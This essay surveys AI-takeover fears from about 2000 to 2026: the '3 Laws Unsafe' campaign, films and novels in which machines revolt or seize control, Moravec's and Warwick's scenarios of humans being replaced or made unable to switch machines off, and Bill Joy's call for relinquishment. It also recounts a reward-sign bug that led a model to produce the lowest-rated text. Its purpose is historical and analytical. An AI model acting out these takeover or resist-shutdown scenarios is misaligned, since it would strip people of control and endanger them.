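The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American charity founded in 2000, used the film *I, Robot* to argue that the Three Laws would not work. The institute, whose main researcher was Eliezer Yudkowsky, wanted to create an AI that was humane by nature. It launched a website called 3 Laws Unsafe on 16 July 2004, the day the film opened in the United States. In the press release *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign*, its executive director, Emerson (2004), called the film "a wonderful chance to engage more people" and described the constraints on its robots as an extremely dangerous approach to moral AI. Emerson also promised articles by several writers, a blog, weekly polls and a reading list. The popular blog Boing Boing (2004) passed on the announcement.

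In its May call for volunteers, *3 Laws Unsafe* (2004), the institute said it hoped to continue Asimov's tradition of taking the laws apart, since his stories often explored their failures. It wanted to correct people who took the laws for a real solution, not Asimov himself.

The press release contained few arguments, but *Asimov Laws* (2004), a text from Accelerating Future, the website of the institute's advocacy director Michael Anissimov, gave several. It argued that words like "human" and "harm" seem simple because people understand them without effort, but that a machine would need enormous complexity to apply them. It also objected that the laws treat the machine as an opponent that wants something else and must be held back by rules. It argued that designers should instead try to build a machine with good goals of its own, which might even turn out kinder than people. This was a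 research programme, and the institute had no working system.

Readers of the technology site Slashdot gave the campaign a mixed reception in the comments under tyleremerson and Carr's *I, Robot Hits the Theaters*. Some objected that Asimov had already made the same point in many stories. Others thought the real danger was an ordinary software bug. One imagined a robot whose program gives great weight to not harming people. Somebody accidentally multiplies that weight by a negative number, and the robot then tries to harm as many people as it can. OpenAI researchers made this kind of mistake in 2019 while training a language model. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, and the model learned to produce the sexually explicit text that human raters had marked lowest. The researchers were asleep during the training and discovered the mistake after it had finished.

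A former employee of an industrial robot company added that real manufacturers put the Third Law above the Second. Customers regularly give orders that would make a robot damage itself, so the robot rejects them. Protecting people still came first, so the company considered it less serious for a robot to freeze than to move unexpectedly.

Professional researchers mostly agreed that the laws were useless, but they didn't share the institute's sense of urgency. In a New Scientist article that Protein's *Asimov’s Moral Code For Robots* reproduces, Alan Bundy of Edinburgh University said the hard part was "building something that would understand them". The British AI developer Steve Grand said the laws were as relevant to robotics as leeches are to modern medicine. He thought they dated from a time when people believed they could program intelligence as a list of logical statements, and he expected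 robots to learn right from wrong as children do. Chris Melhuish, a leading British roboticist, told Salon that the biggest threat his robots posed was that people might trip over them.

Singer (2009) raised the same objection five years later in *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*. He quoted Rodney Brooks of iRobot, the maker of the Roomba, who said the company's robots did not follow the laws because "I can't build Asimov's laws in them". Singer added that much of the money for robotics came from armed forces, which wanted roughly the reverse of the Three Laws: machines that could kill, would not obey just anyone and would not try to avoid being destroyed.

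Bundy's difficulty has since disappeared. A present-day language model can explain the Three Laws, apply them to Evans's bomb case and point out where they conflict. The institute had a different worry, which still applies, because a machine such as VIKI, which can recite all three laws, may understand a rule and still not be governed by it.

### Workers, soldiers and masters

*Battlestar Galactica* returned to television in 2003 with a revolt of artificial workers like the one Čapek had imagined more than eighty years earlier. In the original 1978 series, an alien race created the robotic Cylons. Ronald D. Moore, who developed the new version, made humans their creators. Humans built the Cylons to work and fight, and the Cylons rebelled. After a war and forty years of silence, the Cylons return with nuclear weapons. Just before the attack, Commander William Adama tells an audience that people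 can't play God and then wash their hands of what they have created.

The attack succeeds through a back door in the defence software that lets the Cylons switch off the fleet's newest ships. A Cylon in human form planted it after her lover, a scientist who did not know what she was, gave her access to the defence computers. Adama's old ship survives because he has always refused to network its computers. This account of how a machine might disable an army is more careful than anything in the first two Terminator films, although it depends on a machine that can pass for a person.

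Many critics took the series to be about the war on terror, a reading in which it matters little that the Cylons are machines. In 2006, at the height of the American occupation of Iraq, the series showed Cylons occupying a human settlement and human resistance fighters turning to suicide bombing. In March 2009 the United Nations held a panel discussion on the series, covering human rights and armed conflict.

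*The Post-White Imaginary in Alex Proyas's I, Robot* (Brayton, 2008) similarly argues that the film's robots represent both a threatening white power and an exploited workforce. They have pale faces and Midwestern accents, they do menial jobs, and their main opponent is a black detective who stops a robot he mistakes for a purse-snatcher. When VIKI tells people that they are like children who need saving from themselves, Brayton hears the language that colonial powers used to justify their rule. Not every viewer will accept this reading, but Brayton and the critics of *Battlestar Galactica* make it harder to treat these stories as evidence of a fear of AI, because an audience can enjoy a story about slaves, empires or Iraq without worrying about computers.

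In *The Butlerian Jihad*, the machines have already won. The novel, by Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson, is a prequel to *Dune* (1965), by Brian's father Frank Herbert, and explains the origin of *Dune*'s commandment against making a machine in the likeness of a human mind. A group of human conquerors, the Titans, seized an idle empire by reprogramming its machines, and one of them programmed the machines to seek conquest. Another grew lazy and left more and more of the work to an AI called Omnius, which then took control from the Titans. When a robot that studies human behaviour kills a small child, the child's mother becomes the symbol of a revolt. The human fleet finally uses nuclear weapons to destroy the machines on Earth, and destroys most of everything else there too.

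In Frank Herbert's original *Dune*, the danger came from people who controlled machines. A character recalls that people once turned their thinking over to machines, hoping to be free, but that this only "permitted other men with machines to enslave them". The prequel also begins with human masters, but then replaces them with a computer, which gives the heroes a clearer enemy. Herbert's version requires much less advanced technology, since a machine that only follows orders can still make its owners very powerful.

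### An inheritance and an infestation

*A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, which Steven Spielberg made from a project that Stanley Kubrick had developed for years, has no war. Its hero, David, is a robot child designed to love one person permanently. His adoptive mother activates this love while her own son is seriously ill, then abandons David in a forest after the son recovers. There he meets other discarded robots, which people destroy for entertainment at travelling fairs. One of them, Joe, tells him that people hate robots because "when the end comes, all that will be left is us."

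The film proves Joe right when it jumps forward two thousand years to a frozen world with no people. Slender, gentle beings dig David out of the ice and treasure him because he once knew living humans. They are later generations of robots, though many viewers took them for aliens. They have complete power over the future but never had to seize it. Spielberg doesn't explain how people died out, and the robots seem to regret that they did. Of the stories in the table, this is the only one in which humanity loses everything, and its machines are the least hostile.

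The machines in Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* are too small to see. A company called Xymos has a Pentagon contract for a flying camera made of millions of robots, which bacteria help to manufacture. When the company can't stop the wind from scattering the swarm, it releases swarms into the Nevada desert to evolve a solution. Their software, which the narrator, Jack Forman, wrote for another purpose, is based on how predators hunt. The swarms begin to reproduce, learn and kill, and another strain takes over people's bodies, including that of Forman's wife. Forman destroys them with explosives and a virus that attacks the bacteria.

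Each part of this is a familiar engineering shortcut. The program keeps pursuing its assigned goal in a place where nobody meant it to run, and the company hides the problem because it needs the contract. The physics is less plausible because, as Freeman Dyson wrote in a 2003 review of the novel, air is like treacle to something so small, and a flying creature's top speed shrinks with its length. He put the limit for such a robot at a tenth of an inch per second. At that speed it would take almost eleven hours to cover 100 metres, but Crichton's characters have to run to escape the swarm. The swarm is a smaller-scale version of grey goo, the imagined disaster in which self-copying machines consume the living world.

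### Guilt, weak spots and human motives

People bear much of the blame in nearly all of these works. They abuse the machines in *The Animatrix* and *A.I.*, make them fight in *Battlestar Galactica*, hand them an empire in *The Butlerian Jihad* and release them for money in *Prey*. The stories about abuse are comforting because they suggest that machines would live peacefully with people who treated them decently.

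Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, had already argued against relying on this. Any intelligent agent, even one that only wants to build a giant cheesecake, has reason to stay on good terms with others that can help or hurt it, but only while the two sides are roughly equal. A machine that no longer needed or feared people would treat them well only if it valued them for their own sake, and having been treated kindly would not by itself make it do so. Zero One offers the human nations peace and trade while it still has something to gain from them, and the story doesn't show what it would have offered a century later.

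Human victories also tend to depend on a convenient weakness. In *I, Robot*, Spooner destroys VIKI by injecting microscopic machines into its single core. Skynet, in *Terminator 3* a year earlier, had no core and so could not be shut down. The swarms in *Prey* die of an infection, and the machines of the Matrix need Neo because they can no longer control Smith.

These works differ most in the machines' motives. In the first *Matrix* film, Smith tells Morpheus that humans had their time, like the dinosaur, and then says he hates their smell. Yudkowsky must have had this speech in mind when he wrote that an AI trying to exterminate humanity would not make speeches comparing people to dinosaurs, because "only Evil Hollywood AIs do that". He argued that people resent exploitation because their ancestors lived for millions of years in groups where status decided who got food and mates, and that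 nobody would write that resentment into a machine by accident. The second claim looks weaker now that developers train AI on vast amounts of human writing, which includes plenty of resentful speeches, but his account of where the emotion comes from still holds.

Smith and the Cylons are human in this sense, and a human need drives David's story. The swarms in *Prey* have no feelings about anyone. VIKI falls in between, since it talks like a disappointed parent but acts on a rule from its makers, which it interprets in a way they never intended. *I, Robot* therefore illustrates the problem that worried the Singularity Institute better than *The Matrix* does.

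The film's solution is to make a machine more human. Sonny, a robot whose designer gave it feelings and the freedom to disobey the Three Laws, admits that VIKI's plan is logical but finds it "too heartless", and helps destroy VIKI. Mukerji suspects that viewers side with Sonny out of fondness rather than careful thought. Grau would rather engineers left such traits out, because a robot with its own projects and attachments may have to sacrifice them whenever morality demands it. Grau thinks it could be wrong to build a creature with that conflict when engineers could build one without it.

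## Which scientists expected machines to replace people, and on what grounds?

In books for the general public, four researchers tried to explain how much computing a thinking machine would need and when it would arrive, which screenwriters didn't have to do. Hans Moravec, who had built robots since the 1970s and worked at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote *Robot* (1999). Ray Kurzweil, whose companies had sold machines that read print aloud and recognised speech, wrote *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, wrote *March of the Machines* (1997). Hugo de Garis, who led projects to build "artificial brains" in Belgium and China, wrote *The Artilect War* (2005).

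| Forecaster | Date | Mechanism | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Robots match people by 2040 and surpass them well before 2050 | Robots do all the work, and their descendants in space outgrow the Earth | Welcomed it |
| Kurzweil | Brain-scale hardware by about 2020, and machines that pass as human in conversation by 2029 | Engineers copy the brain's design, and people merge with machines by 2099 | Welcomed it, with some worry |
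| Warwick | In 1999, human-level machines in 20 to 30 years | People come to depend on networks that they can't switch off | Feared it |
| De Garis | War in the second half of the twenty-first century | People fight over whether to build godlike machines | Both |

### How much computing does a brain do?

Moravec looked for a piece of the nervous system whose work engineers could already reproduce, and chose the retina, at the back of the eye. Part of it is a layer of circuitry a tenth of a millimetre thick that detects edges and movement. In *Scientific American* in December 1999, Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, reasoned from there to the whole brain:

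1. The circuitry covers about a million small regions of the image and checks each one about ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
2. An efficient robot-vision program needs at least 100 computer instructions for one detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000 million instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The circuitry weighs about 0.02 grams and the brain about 1,500 grams, which is 75,000 times as much.
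4. Matching the brain therefore takes 75 million MIPS. Moravec rounded this up to 100 million, or 100 trillion instructions a second.

The third step is the doubtful one, because it assumes that a gram of brain does as much computing as a gram of retina. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so an estimate based on neuron count instead of weight would be only about a hundredth of Moravec's. Moravec preferred weight because one large neuron with thousands of connections might compute as much as dozens of small ones.

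In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) used Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. A chess program on an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions to examine a position, so Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second, matched an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS at chess. This is a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and if the estimate for the brain had been ten times higher, one part in 300 would have sounded just as plausible.

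In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing speed by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. The result, 20 million billion calculations a second, is 200 times Moravec's figure. Kurzweil assumed that a computer must reproduce every signal in the brain, whereas Moravec estimated how much computation an efficient program would need to get the same result.

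### Extending Moore's law

A good desktop computer in 1999 ran at about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second), enough to match the processing of one retina. The table shows when a computer of the same price would match a brain, depending on how fast computing power doubles.

| Estimate for the brain | Doubling every year | Every 18 months | Every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec: 100 trillion a second | 2016 | 2024 | 2032 |
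| Kurzweil: 20 million billion a second | 2023 | 2035 | 2048 |

Moravec thought that the time computing power took to double had shrunk from two years after the war to 18 months in the 1980s and one year in the 1990s. But he allowed until nearly 2030 for a cheap machine with the power of a brain, and until 2040 for a robot that could use that power. This left plenty of room on hardware, since a desktop in 2040 would have about 15 times the power he thought necessary even if computing power doubled every two years.

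In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil started with $2,000 worth of specialised chips that performed 2 billion connection calculations a second in 1997. He assumed this figure would double every year, reaching roughly the power of a human brain after 23 doublings, in 2020. By 2001 he had moved the date for a $1,000 machine with that power to 2023, according to *Ray Kurzweil -- Moore's law extrapolations* (2004), a post on the blog A Little Ludwig Goes a Long Way. He expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of the whole human race by 2049. That is an increase of about 10 billion times in 26 years, which requires a doubling roughly every nine months.

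Warwick gave no comparable estimate for the brain. If computing power doubled every 18 months, a desktop would be between 10,000 and a million times as powerful as a 1999 model after his twenty to thirty years. The resulting range of computing power includes Moravec's target but falls short of Kurzweil's.

Large errors in estimating the brain's computing power can have little effect on forecasts like these. If Moravec's figure were a hundred times too low, the machine would arrive only ten years later, assuming computing power doubles every 18 months. The forecasts depend far more on whether the doubling continues and whether faster hardware leads to more intelligent machines. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Nick Bostrom compared several estimates of the brain's power and argued that superhuman AI would probably arrive in the first third of the 21st century.

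Moravec had pushed back his predicted dates before. In the 1970s he thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect a million cheap processors and match the brain in about ten years. As he recounted in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), nobody funded such a project, and his estimate of the computing power needed rose a hundredfold between the 1970s and the late 1990s. He had also begun to ask when a personal computer could match the brain, which is harder than doing it with a project costing billions.

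### Why Moravec called robots our children

Moravec expected four generations of robots, about a decade apart, with minds like those of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a human. The first, due in 2010, would do almost any simple chore it had a program for. The second would learn from rewards and punishments, the third would rehearse actions in a simulated world, and the fourth would reason. By about 2040, he expected, robots would do every job better than people, and people would live on taxes paid by fully automated companies.

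In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview for *Wired*, Moravec told Platt how humans would later go extinct. Companies would send robots into space, where raw materials are plentiful and nobody regulates them. One company would go bankrupt and leave its robots without an owner. The robots would copy themselves, compete and become far more intelligent than anything on Earth, and eventually they would want the planet's matter for their own purposes. Moravec didn't think humanity would last long after that, but he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless". He put the probability of his projection at 50% or more.

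Moravec could describe human extinction cheerfully because he didn't think biology was what mattered about people. He told the journalist Andrew Smith that the human genome holds a few billion bits of information, while libraries hold trillions, and that robots would inherit the libraries. In Smith's *Alas, mankind, we knew him …* (2001), he compared being replaced by robots to having children who decide that they no longer need their parents. He predicted the end of humans as a biological species, but denied that this would be a "demise" because their culture would continue. He also thought staying biological was riskier, because sooner or later a comet or a disease would kill everyone.

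Moravec's comparison of robots to children has two problems. First, children don't usually use up the planet their parents live on, and parents choose to have children. When Platt asked about people who didn't want this future, Moravec answered that they would get used to it. Second, Moravec expected robots to keep many human values because people would write their first programs, but he also expected fierce competition in space to shape their descendants. A robot that spent energy on human values would lose to one that didn't, unless those values helped it compete. He hoped the winners would be curious enough about their origins to recreate humanity in a simulation.

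Others found the vision repellent. Platt reports that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, said Moravec's earlier book *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and that the mathematician Roger Penrose twice used the word "horrific". Kurzweil was more cautious than Moravec. He expected people to add machinery to their own brains until the distinction between human and computer disappeared, but he gave humanity only a 50% chance of survival and joked that people had always accused him of optimism.

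### Warwick's human farms

Warwick argued that humans dominate the Earth because they are the most intelligent species, and that they farm, cage or kill the others. He predicted that machines would become more intelligent than humans and treat them in a similar way. In *Come in humans, your time is up*, published the day after his book, Warwick (1997) warned readers to prepare for slavery, human farms and perhaps human pets.

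People keep cattle for beef, but the comparison doesn't explain what a machine would gain from a farm. Warwick was more persuasive on why machines would be hard to switch off. An army that lets a network fire its missiles can't safely turn it off while an enemy has one too, and he thought the internet was already too big and too useful to shut down. Like Vinge's point about competition, this argument doesn't depend on machines being hostile.

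Warwick's predicted dates changed between 1995 and 1999. In Connor's *Machines 'could take over planet'* (1995), he expected a computer with some human thinking abilities within 50 years and thought a takeover was possible by the end of the twenty-first century. The publisher's description of his 1997 book suggested that robots could be as intelligent as humans in ten years, and called for a treaty to stop dangerous machines from spreading. In Salon's *Professor cyborg* (1999), his estimate was 20 to 30 years.

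Warwick's remedy was for people to become cyborgs by merging with machines. In August 1998 he had a capsule of electronics placed under the skin of his arm for nine days, so that doors opened and lights came on as he walked through his department. The capsule didn't make him more intelligent, since it did only what a badge in his pocket could have done. A later implant, in 2002, connected a nerve in his arm to a computer and let him move a robot hand. Even if the remedy worked, it might not have protected people who remained ordinary humans. Warwick told Smith that cyborgs' values would probably change, and compared how they would likely see ordinary humans to how humans see cows.

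Colleagues doubted some of this. Times Higher Education's *Slaves of the machines* (2000), a friendly review of his next book, says he pushed his arguments to sensational extremes and that more cautious academics held this against him.

### De Garis and a war between people

De Garis called the machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects. He expected Moore's law to shrink computer memory to one bit per atom by 2020. An object the size of an apple contains about a trillion trillion atoms, and if each could switch a quadrillion times a second, the object would perform roughly 10^40 operations a second. De Garis put the brain at 10^16, so the object would be a trillion trillion times faster.

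Moore's law alone would take much longer to produce such a machine. A 1999 desktop would need 103 doublings in speed to reach 10^40 operations a second. De Garis counted changes to single bits, and one computer instruction involves many of these, but even at a million per instruction the desktop would still need about 83 doublings. At 18 months each, those would take until the 2120s. The war he predicted doesn't depend on an apple-sized computer, though, because he expected household robots to alarm people long before then, as each year's model came closer to its owner's intelligence.

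De Garis predicted that humanity would split into Cosmists, who want to build artilects, and Terrans, who don't. The Terrans fear that artilects will regard people as pests. In a 2001 draft of *The Artilect War*, de Garis pointed out that people swat mosquitoes without admiring their billions of cells. He thought that artilects might well respect their makers, but that nobody could be certain, and that the only way to eliminate the risk was never to build them. A Terran who accepts this will consider killing a few million Cosmists to save billions of people. The Terrans also have to strike early, because they couldn't defeat an artilect once it existed. The Cosmists can foresee this, so they arm themselves first. A third group, the Cyborgs, hopes to avoid the conflict by turning people into artilects, but the Terrans would see these converted people as artilects too.

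In de Garis's scenario, billions of people die in a war between humans over a machine that may not exist yet. He got the death toll by extending a graph of major wars. He gave 1 million deaths for the Napoleonic Wars and 50 to 100 million for the Second World War, about 130 years later. Another 130 years of growth at that rate leads to several billion in the 2070s. But he based the graph on three wars, and no war in the sixty years before his book had come close to the Second World War's death toll, although governments had weapons that could have killed far more people.

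De Garis also asked his lecture audiences to vote on whether humanity should build artilects, and they usually split between 60/40 and 40/60. He took this as a sign of how bitter the conflict would be. But he also noticed that most people were torn, as he was, and people who can see both sides are unlikely to fight a war of extermination.

De Garis (2001), in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, valued one artilect at a trillion trillion trillion human beings and thought that never building it would be a worse tragedy than human extinction. Yet he raised the alarm so that people could stop the work if they chose. He wanted the work to continue for another 30 years or so first, because its products would be too useful to give up. Given the economic and military pressures he described, waiting that long would make the work much harder to stop.

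### Three objections, and the replies

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who had helped to popularise virtual reality, disputed the idea that faster hardware would lead to intelligent machines in his 2000 essay *One Half a Manifesto*. He argued that software doesn't improve on a schedule as chips do. Programs had grown slower and more bloated as computers grew faster, and large ones still broke in ways that their makers couldn't predict. Bad software would therefore limit even a computer with the power of a brain.

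The economist Robin Hanson had made a related point in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). Moravec had argued that AI seemed slow only because researchers had used machines of about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, and that vision, speech and chess had progressed once researchers got faster ones. Hanson replied that many researchers had avoided those fields because they needed so much computing. They worked instead on problems where programs were limited by how much knowledge they contained, which faster hardware would not increase. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers were suddenly given enormous machines, but he held that, for the time being, computing power determined how fast AI progressed.

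Kurzweil replied to Lanier that software had improved. A speech-recognition program that cost $5,000 in 1985 recognized 1,000 words, while one that cost $50 in 2000 recognized 100,000. He admitted in Edge's *The Singularity* that people disputed the software far more than the hardware. To get the software, Kurzweil (2000) proposed scanning a brain in enough detail to copy it, which would require understanding its small parts but not the whole. He also argued, in a reply reprinted in *Responses to contrarianism in AI*, that the genome holds only 30 to 100 million bytes of information, so the brain's basic design can't be hopelessly complicated. This is a fair point about the length of the genetic instructions, but short instructions can still be very hard to understand.

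The philosopher John Searle made a different objection when he reviewed *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999. He relied on a thought experiment he had published in 1980. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book that tells him which Chinese symbols to send out in answer to those that come in. People outside believe they are talking to a Chinese speaker, but the man doesn't understand the messages. Searle argued that computers also only follow rules for handling symbols, so computation alone can't produce understanding, however fast it becomes. He thought Deep Blue didn't even know it was playing chess.

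Kurzweil replied that the man in the room is only one part of the system, and that a single neuron doesn't understand Chinese either. Moravec proposed a test. If brains have some ability that computers lack, robots with enough computing power will still fail at some specific skill, and scientists can look for the missing ingredient. He saw no sign of such an ingredient. His test doesn't fully answer Searle, who assumes that the room passes every test.

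The dispute has little bearing on the danger of a takeover, since Kasparov lost whether or not Deep Blue knew what chess was. But it matters a great deal for Moravec's consolation. The philosopher John Leslie told Smith that being replaced by conscious machines might be fine, but that being replaced by machines without consciousness would be a disaster. If Searle is right, Moravec's "children" might inherit our libraries without being conscious of anything in them.

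Rodney Brooks, who directed the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in *Nature* in 2001 that robots still behaved much less like living things than their builders had hoped, and suggested that researchers might be missing some basic idea. Moravec had worked on robots for a decade by 1979, when his robot took five hours to travel 90 feet and reached its goal three times out of four. He blamed weak computers. By 1999 he thought that about 1,000 MIPS would be enough for a robot to find its way around an unfamiliar building, and that such machines were less than ten years away.

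Brooks expected personal computers to overtake the brain in raw power within 20 years, according to Warwick's review *Now monkeys control robots* (Times Higher Education, 2002). But Brooks didn't expect machines to take over, because he thought people would merge with them first.

### The forecasts in late 2026

Moravec's hardware forecast was close. A $999 graphics card released in January 2025 performs about 56 trillion standard calculations a second, a little over half of his figure for the brain, and several times more at the lower precision that AI programs often use. The match is rough because a graphics card's calculations aren't the same as the instructions he counted. Kurzweil's figure for the brain is about 350 times the card's standard speed, and his dates of 2020 and 2023 for a cheap machine were too early. De Garis's date for memory was also wrong. IBM researchers stored a bit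 on a single atom in 2017, but only in a laboratory near absolute zero.

Machines could hold convincing conversations sooner than Kurzweil expected. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, judges spent five minutes exchanging messages with a person and with a language model that researchers had told to play a character. They picked the model as the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil also predicted that by 2029 most people would accept machines' claims to be conscious, but so far most people don't.

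Reasoning came much sooner than Moravec expected, and before the abilities he thought it would need. He pictured human skills as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. AI has now solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and it often finishes programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Over a billion people use it, many of them for conversation. Household robots have progressed about as far as Brooks would have expected. Vacuum cleaners that map a home are common, but the machine predicted for 2010, which could do almost any simple chore, is still at an early stage.

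Moravec thought AI would not arrive until computers were cheap, because nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one human when millions of humans were available. Companies have instead spent billions of dollars on data centres to train single models. They can afford to because they can copy a trained model as often as they like, an advantage Moravec had pointed out in 1998.

Language models weaken Lanier's and Hanson's objections. Programmers never wrote down everything a machine would need to know, but language models learned it from enormous amounts of text, so more computing did lead to more knowledge. Kurzweil was right to expect success from neural networks, programs loosely modelled on connected brain cells, though that success didn't require scanning a brain. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* traces the designs of these networks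 to the 1950s and 1960s.

Warwick's window of 2019 to 2029 looks reasonable for machine intelligence, but the ten years given in his publisher's blurb does not, and few healthy people have had themselves wired to a computer to keep up with machines. De Garis's war is still decades away by his timetable, but the political argument he expected to precede it has begun. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI in the United States. De Garis had expected clever household robots to start the argument, but most homes had no such robots when it began.

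## What did Bill Joy and Stephen Hawking warn of, and how were they answered?

Kurzweil's forecasts alarmed Bill Joy, the co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who had led work on an influential version of the Unix operating system. In the autumn of 1998, Joy met Kurzweil in a hotel bar after a conference and listened to him argue with John Searle about whether robots could be conscious. Joy had always thought of conscious robots as science fiction. Kurzweil gave him part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* to read before publication, and Joy felt sure that it understated the danger.

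Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, set out his worries in the April issue of the technology magazine *Wired*. The essay wanders through his childhood, the atomic bomb and the Dalai Lama, but its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which Joy abbreviated to GNR, can all produce things that copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but one engineered germ or tiny machine can become many.
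2. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information. GNR will mostly require knowledge, which people can copy freely.
3. So individuals and small groups will be able to cause destruction that once took a state. Joy called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".
4. Companies develop GNR for profit, so governments can't confine the work to military laboratories as they did with the bomb.
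5. Defences would be at least as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop, and escaping into space would leave most people behind.
6. So people should give up the most dangerous research.

Joy gave no figures for step 3, but a hypothetical example shows why the number of people matters. If ten governments could each cause a catastrophe, and each had a one in 1,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the risk would be about 1% a year. If a million people could each cause one, and each had only a one in a million chance of doing so, the risk would be about 63% a year.

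Self-copying increases the danger because it removes the need for a large stockpile. Joy quoted Eric Drexler's warning that tiny replicators could reduce the living world to dust in days, a disaster known as grey goo. All life on Earth has a dry weight of about a trillion tonnes. A replicator weighing a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium, would need 100 doublings to reach that weight, which would take just over four days at one doubling an hour. Growth would slow long before then, because replicators in the middle of the mass would run out of material and those at the edge could spread only as fast as they could travel.

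### How much of the essay is about robots?

Robots dominate the opening of Joy's essay, but when he discusses the three technologies in turn, he gives robotics four paragraphs, genetic engineering eight and nanotechnology about fourteen. He expected computers to be a million times as powerful by 2030 as they were in 2000. He thought that might make an intelligent robot possible, and that it was "only a small step" from there to a robot species that made improved copies of itself.

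The step from an intelligent robot to one that can copy itself is much larger than Joy suggested. People are intelligent, but no one person could make a computer from sand and ore. A robot that copied itself would need chips, motors and batteries, and the factories that make them. For the same reason, robots don't fit well with Joy's warning that individuals could cause mass harm. A skilled person with a grudge might one day make a virus in a small laboratory, but could not build an army of robots there.

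Software is easy to copy, but Joy, who had worked on computer networks for 25 years, thought that out-of-control copying on a network would at worst disable machines or take down the network. In *Terminator 3*, released three years later, a program that spreads this way starts a nuclear war.

Joy took most of his case about robots from other people. The passage that troubled him most in Kurzweil's book describes a society that lets machines make more and more decisions because they make better ones. Eventually the decisions become too complicated for people to make, and nobody can switch the machines off because society would collapse without them. If people do keep control, the passage continues, only a small elite will have it, and they will no longer need anyone else's work. They might kill the rest of humanity, let it die out, or keep it contented, like a pet.

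Joy learned only when he turned the page that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had written the passage. Kaczynski, a former mathematician, had killed three people with bombs over 17 years and badly injured a friend of Joy's, the computer scientist David Gelernter. Joy called him criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. He began showing friends the passage and watching their faces when they found out who had written it.

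Kaczynski's crimes have no bearing on whether the argument is right. Donald Michie had described a similar dependence on automatic networks in 1973, and Warwick had given such dependence as a reason why people might be unable to turn machines off. The argument's weakness is that it offers no way to recognise the last moment when people could still switch the machines off.

Joy borrowed from Moravec a comparison with the mammals of South America. Moravec wrote that after a land bridge joined the continent to North America, northern species wiped out almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. He argued that in a completely free market, superior robots would do the same to people by bidding up the price of land and energy until humans could no longer afford to live. But South America still has about a hundred species of opossum, and a relative of theirs lives as far north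 as Canada. Moravec himself thought governments could keep people from being priced out, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robots' industries.

Joy also flew to Los Angeles to consult Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer whose judgement he trusted more than anyone's. Over dinner, he asked Hillis about Kurzweil's idea that people would merge with robots. Hillis said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Joy was not reassured, and doubted that a person copied into a machine would still be human in any sense he understood.

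### Relinquishment

Joy called his remedy relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He was thinking of the atomic bomb, which American scientists started building because they feared that Hitler would get one. They carried on after Germany surrendered, by which time the first test was close. Joy thought that work on genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could gain the same momentum, driven by profit instead of war.

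Joy's example of successful relinquishment was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. These weapons were hard to invent but would be easy to copy, so a powerful country was safer if nobody invented them. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972, and a treaty on chemical weapons in 1993.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is a less encouraging example than Joy suggested, because the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest germ-weapons programme in history. Joy wanted to monitor genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) with a much larger version of the system for checking on biological weapons, but no such system existed because the convention has no inspectors. He admitted that checking would be harder for GNR because a laboratory that makes medicines may look much like one that makes weapons. Inspectors would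 need access to companies' secrets, and scientists would have to swear an oath and report colleagues who broke it.

This remedy is also hard to reconcile with Kaczynski's passage. To stop a single person from making a plague, someone would have to watch every laboratory and perhaps every computer, and the watchers would gain great power over everyone else. Joy expected people to resist the loss of privacy, but he did not discuss what a government might do with so much information.

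AI has turned out to be easier to monitor than Joy's argument implies, because building the strongest models requires data centres, which are much harder to hide than a laboratory bench. But anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it, and Joy's worry about freely copied knowledge then applies in full.

### "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?"

Joy defended his views at "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?", a symposium at Stanford University on 1 April 2000 organised by Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. In an announcement reproduced by the Foresight Institute, the organisers presented it as a response to the 1999 books by Kurzweil and Moravec, and asked whether the books' claims were reasonable or "complete fiction". According to Ceptual Institute's report of the same title, written by an audience member, 700 to 800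 people came and the discussion lasted about five hours.

| Speaker | Known for | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | Reading machines, speech recognition and forecasts | Expected enormous benefits, and conceded late in the day that some caution was wise |
| Hans Moravec | Mobile robots | Thought that faster computers were the main thing missing |
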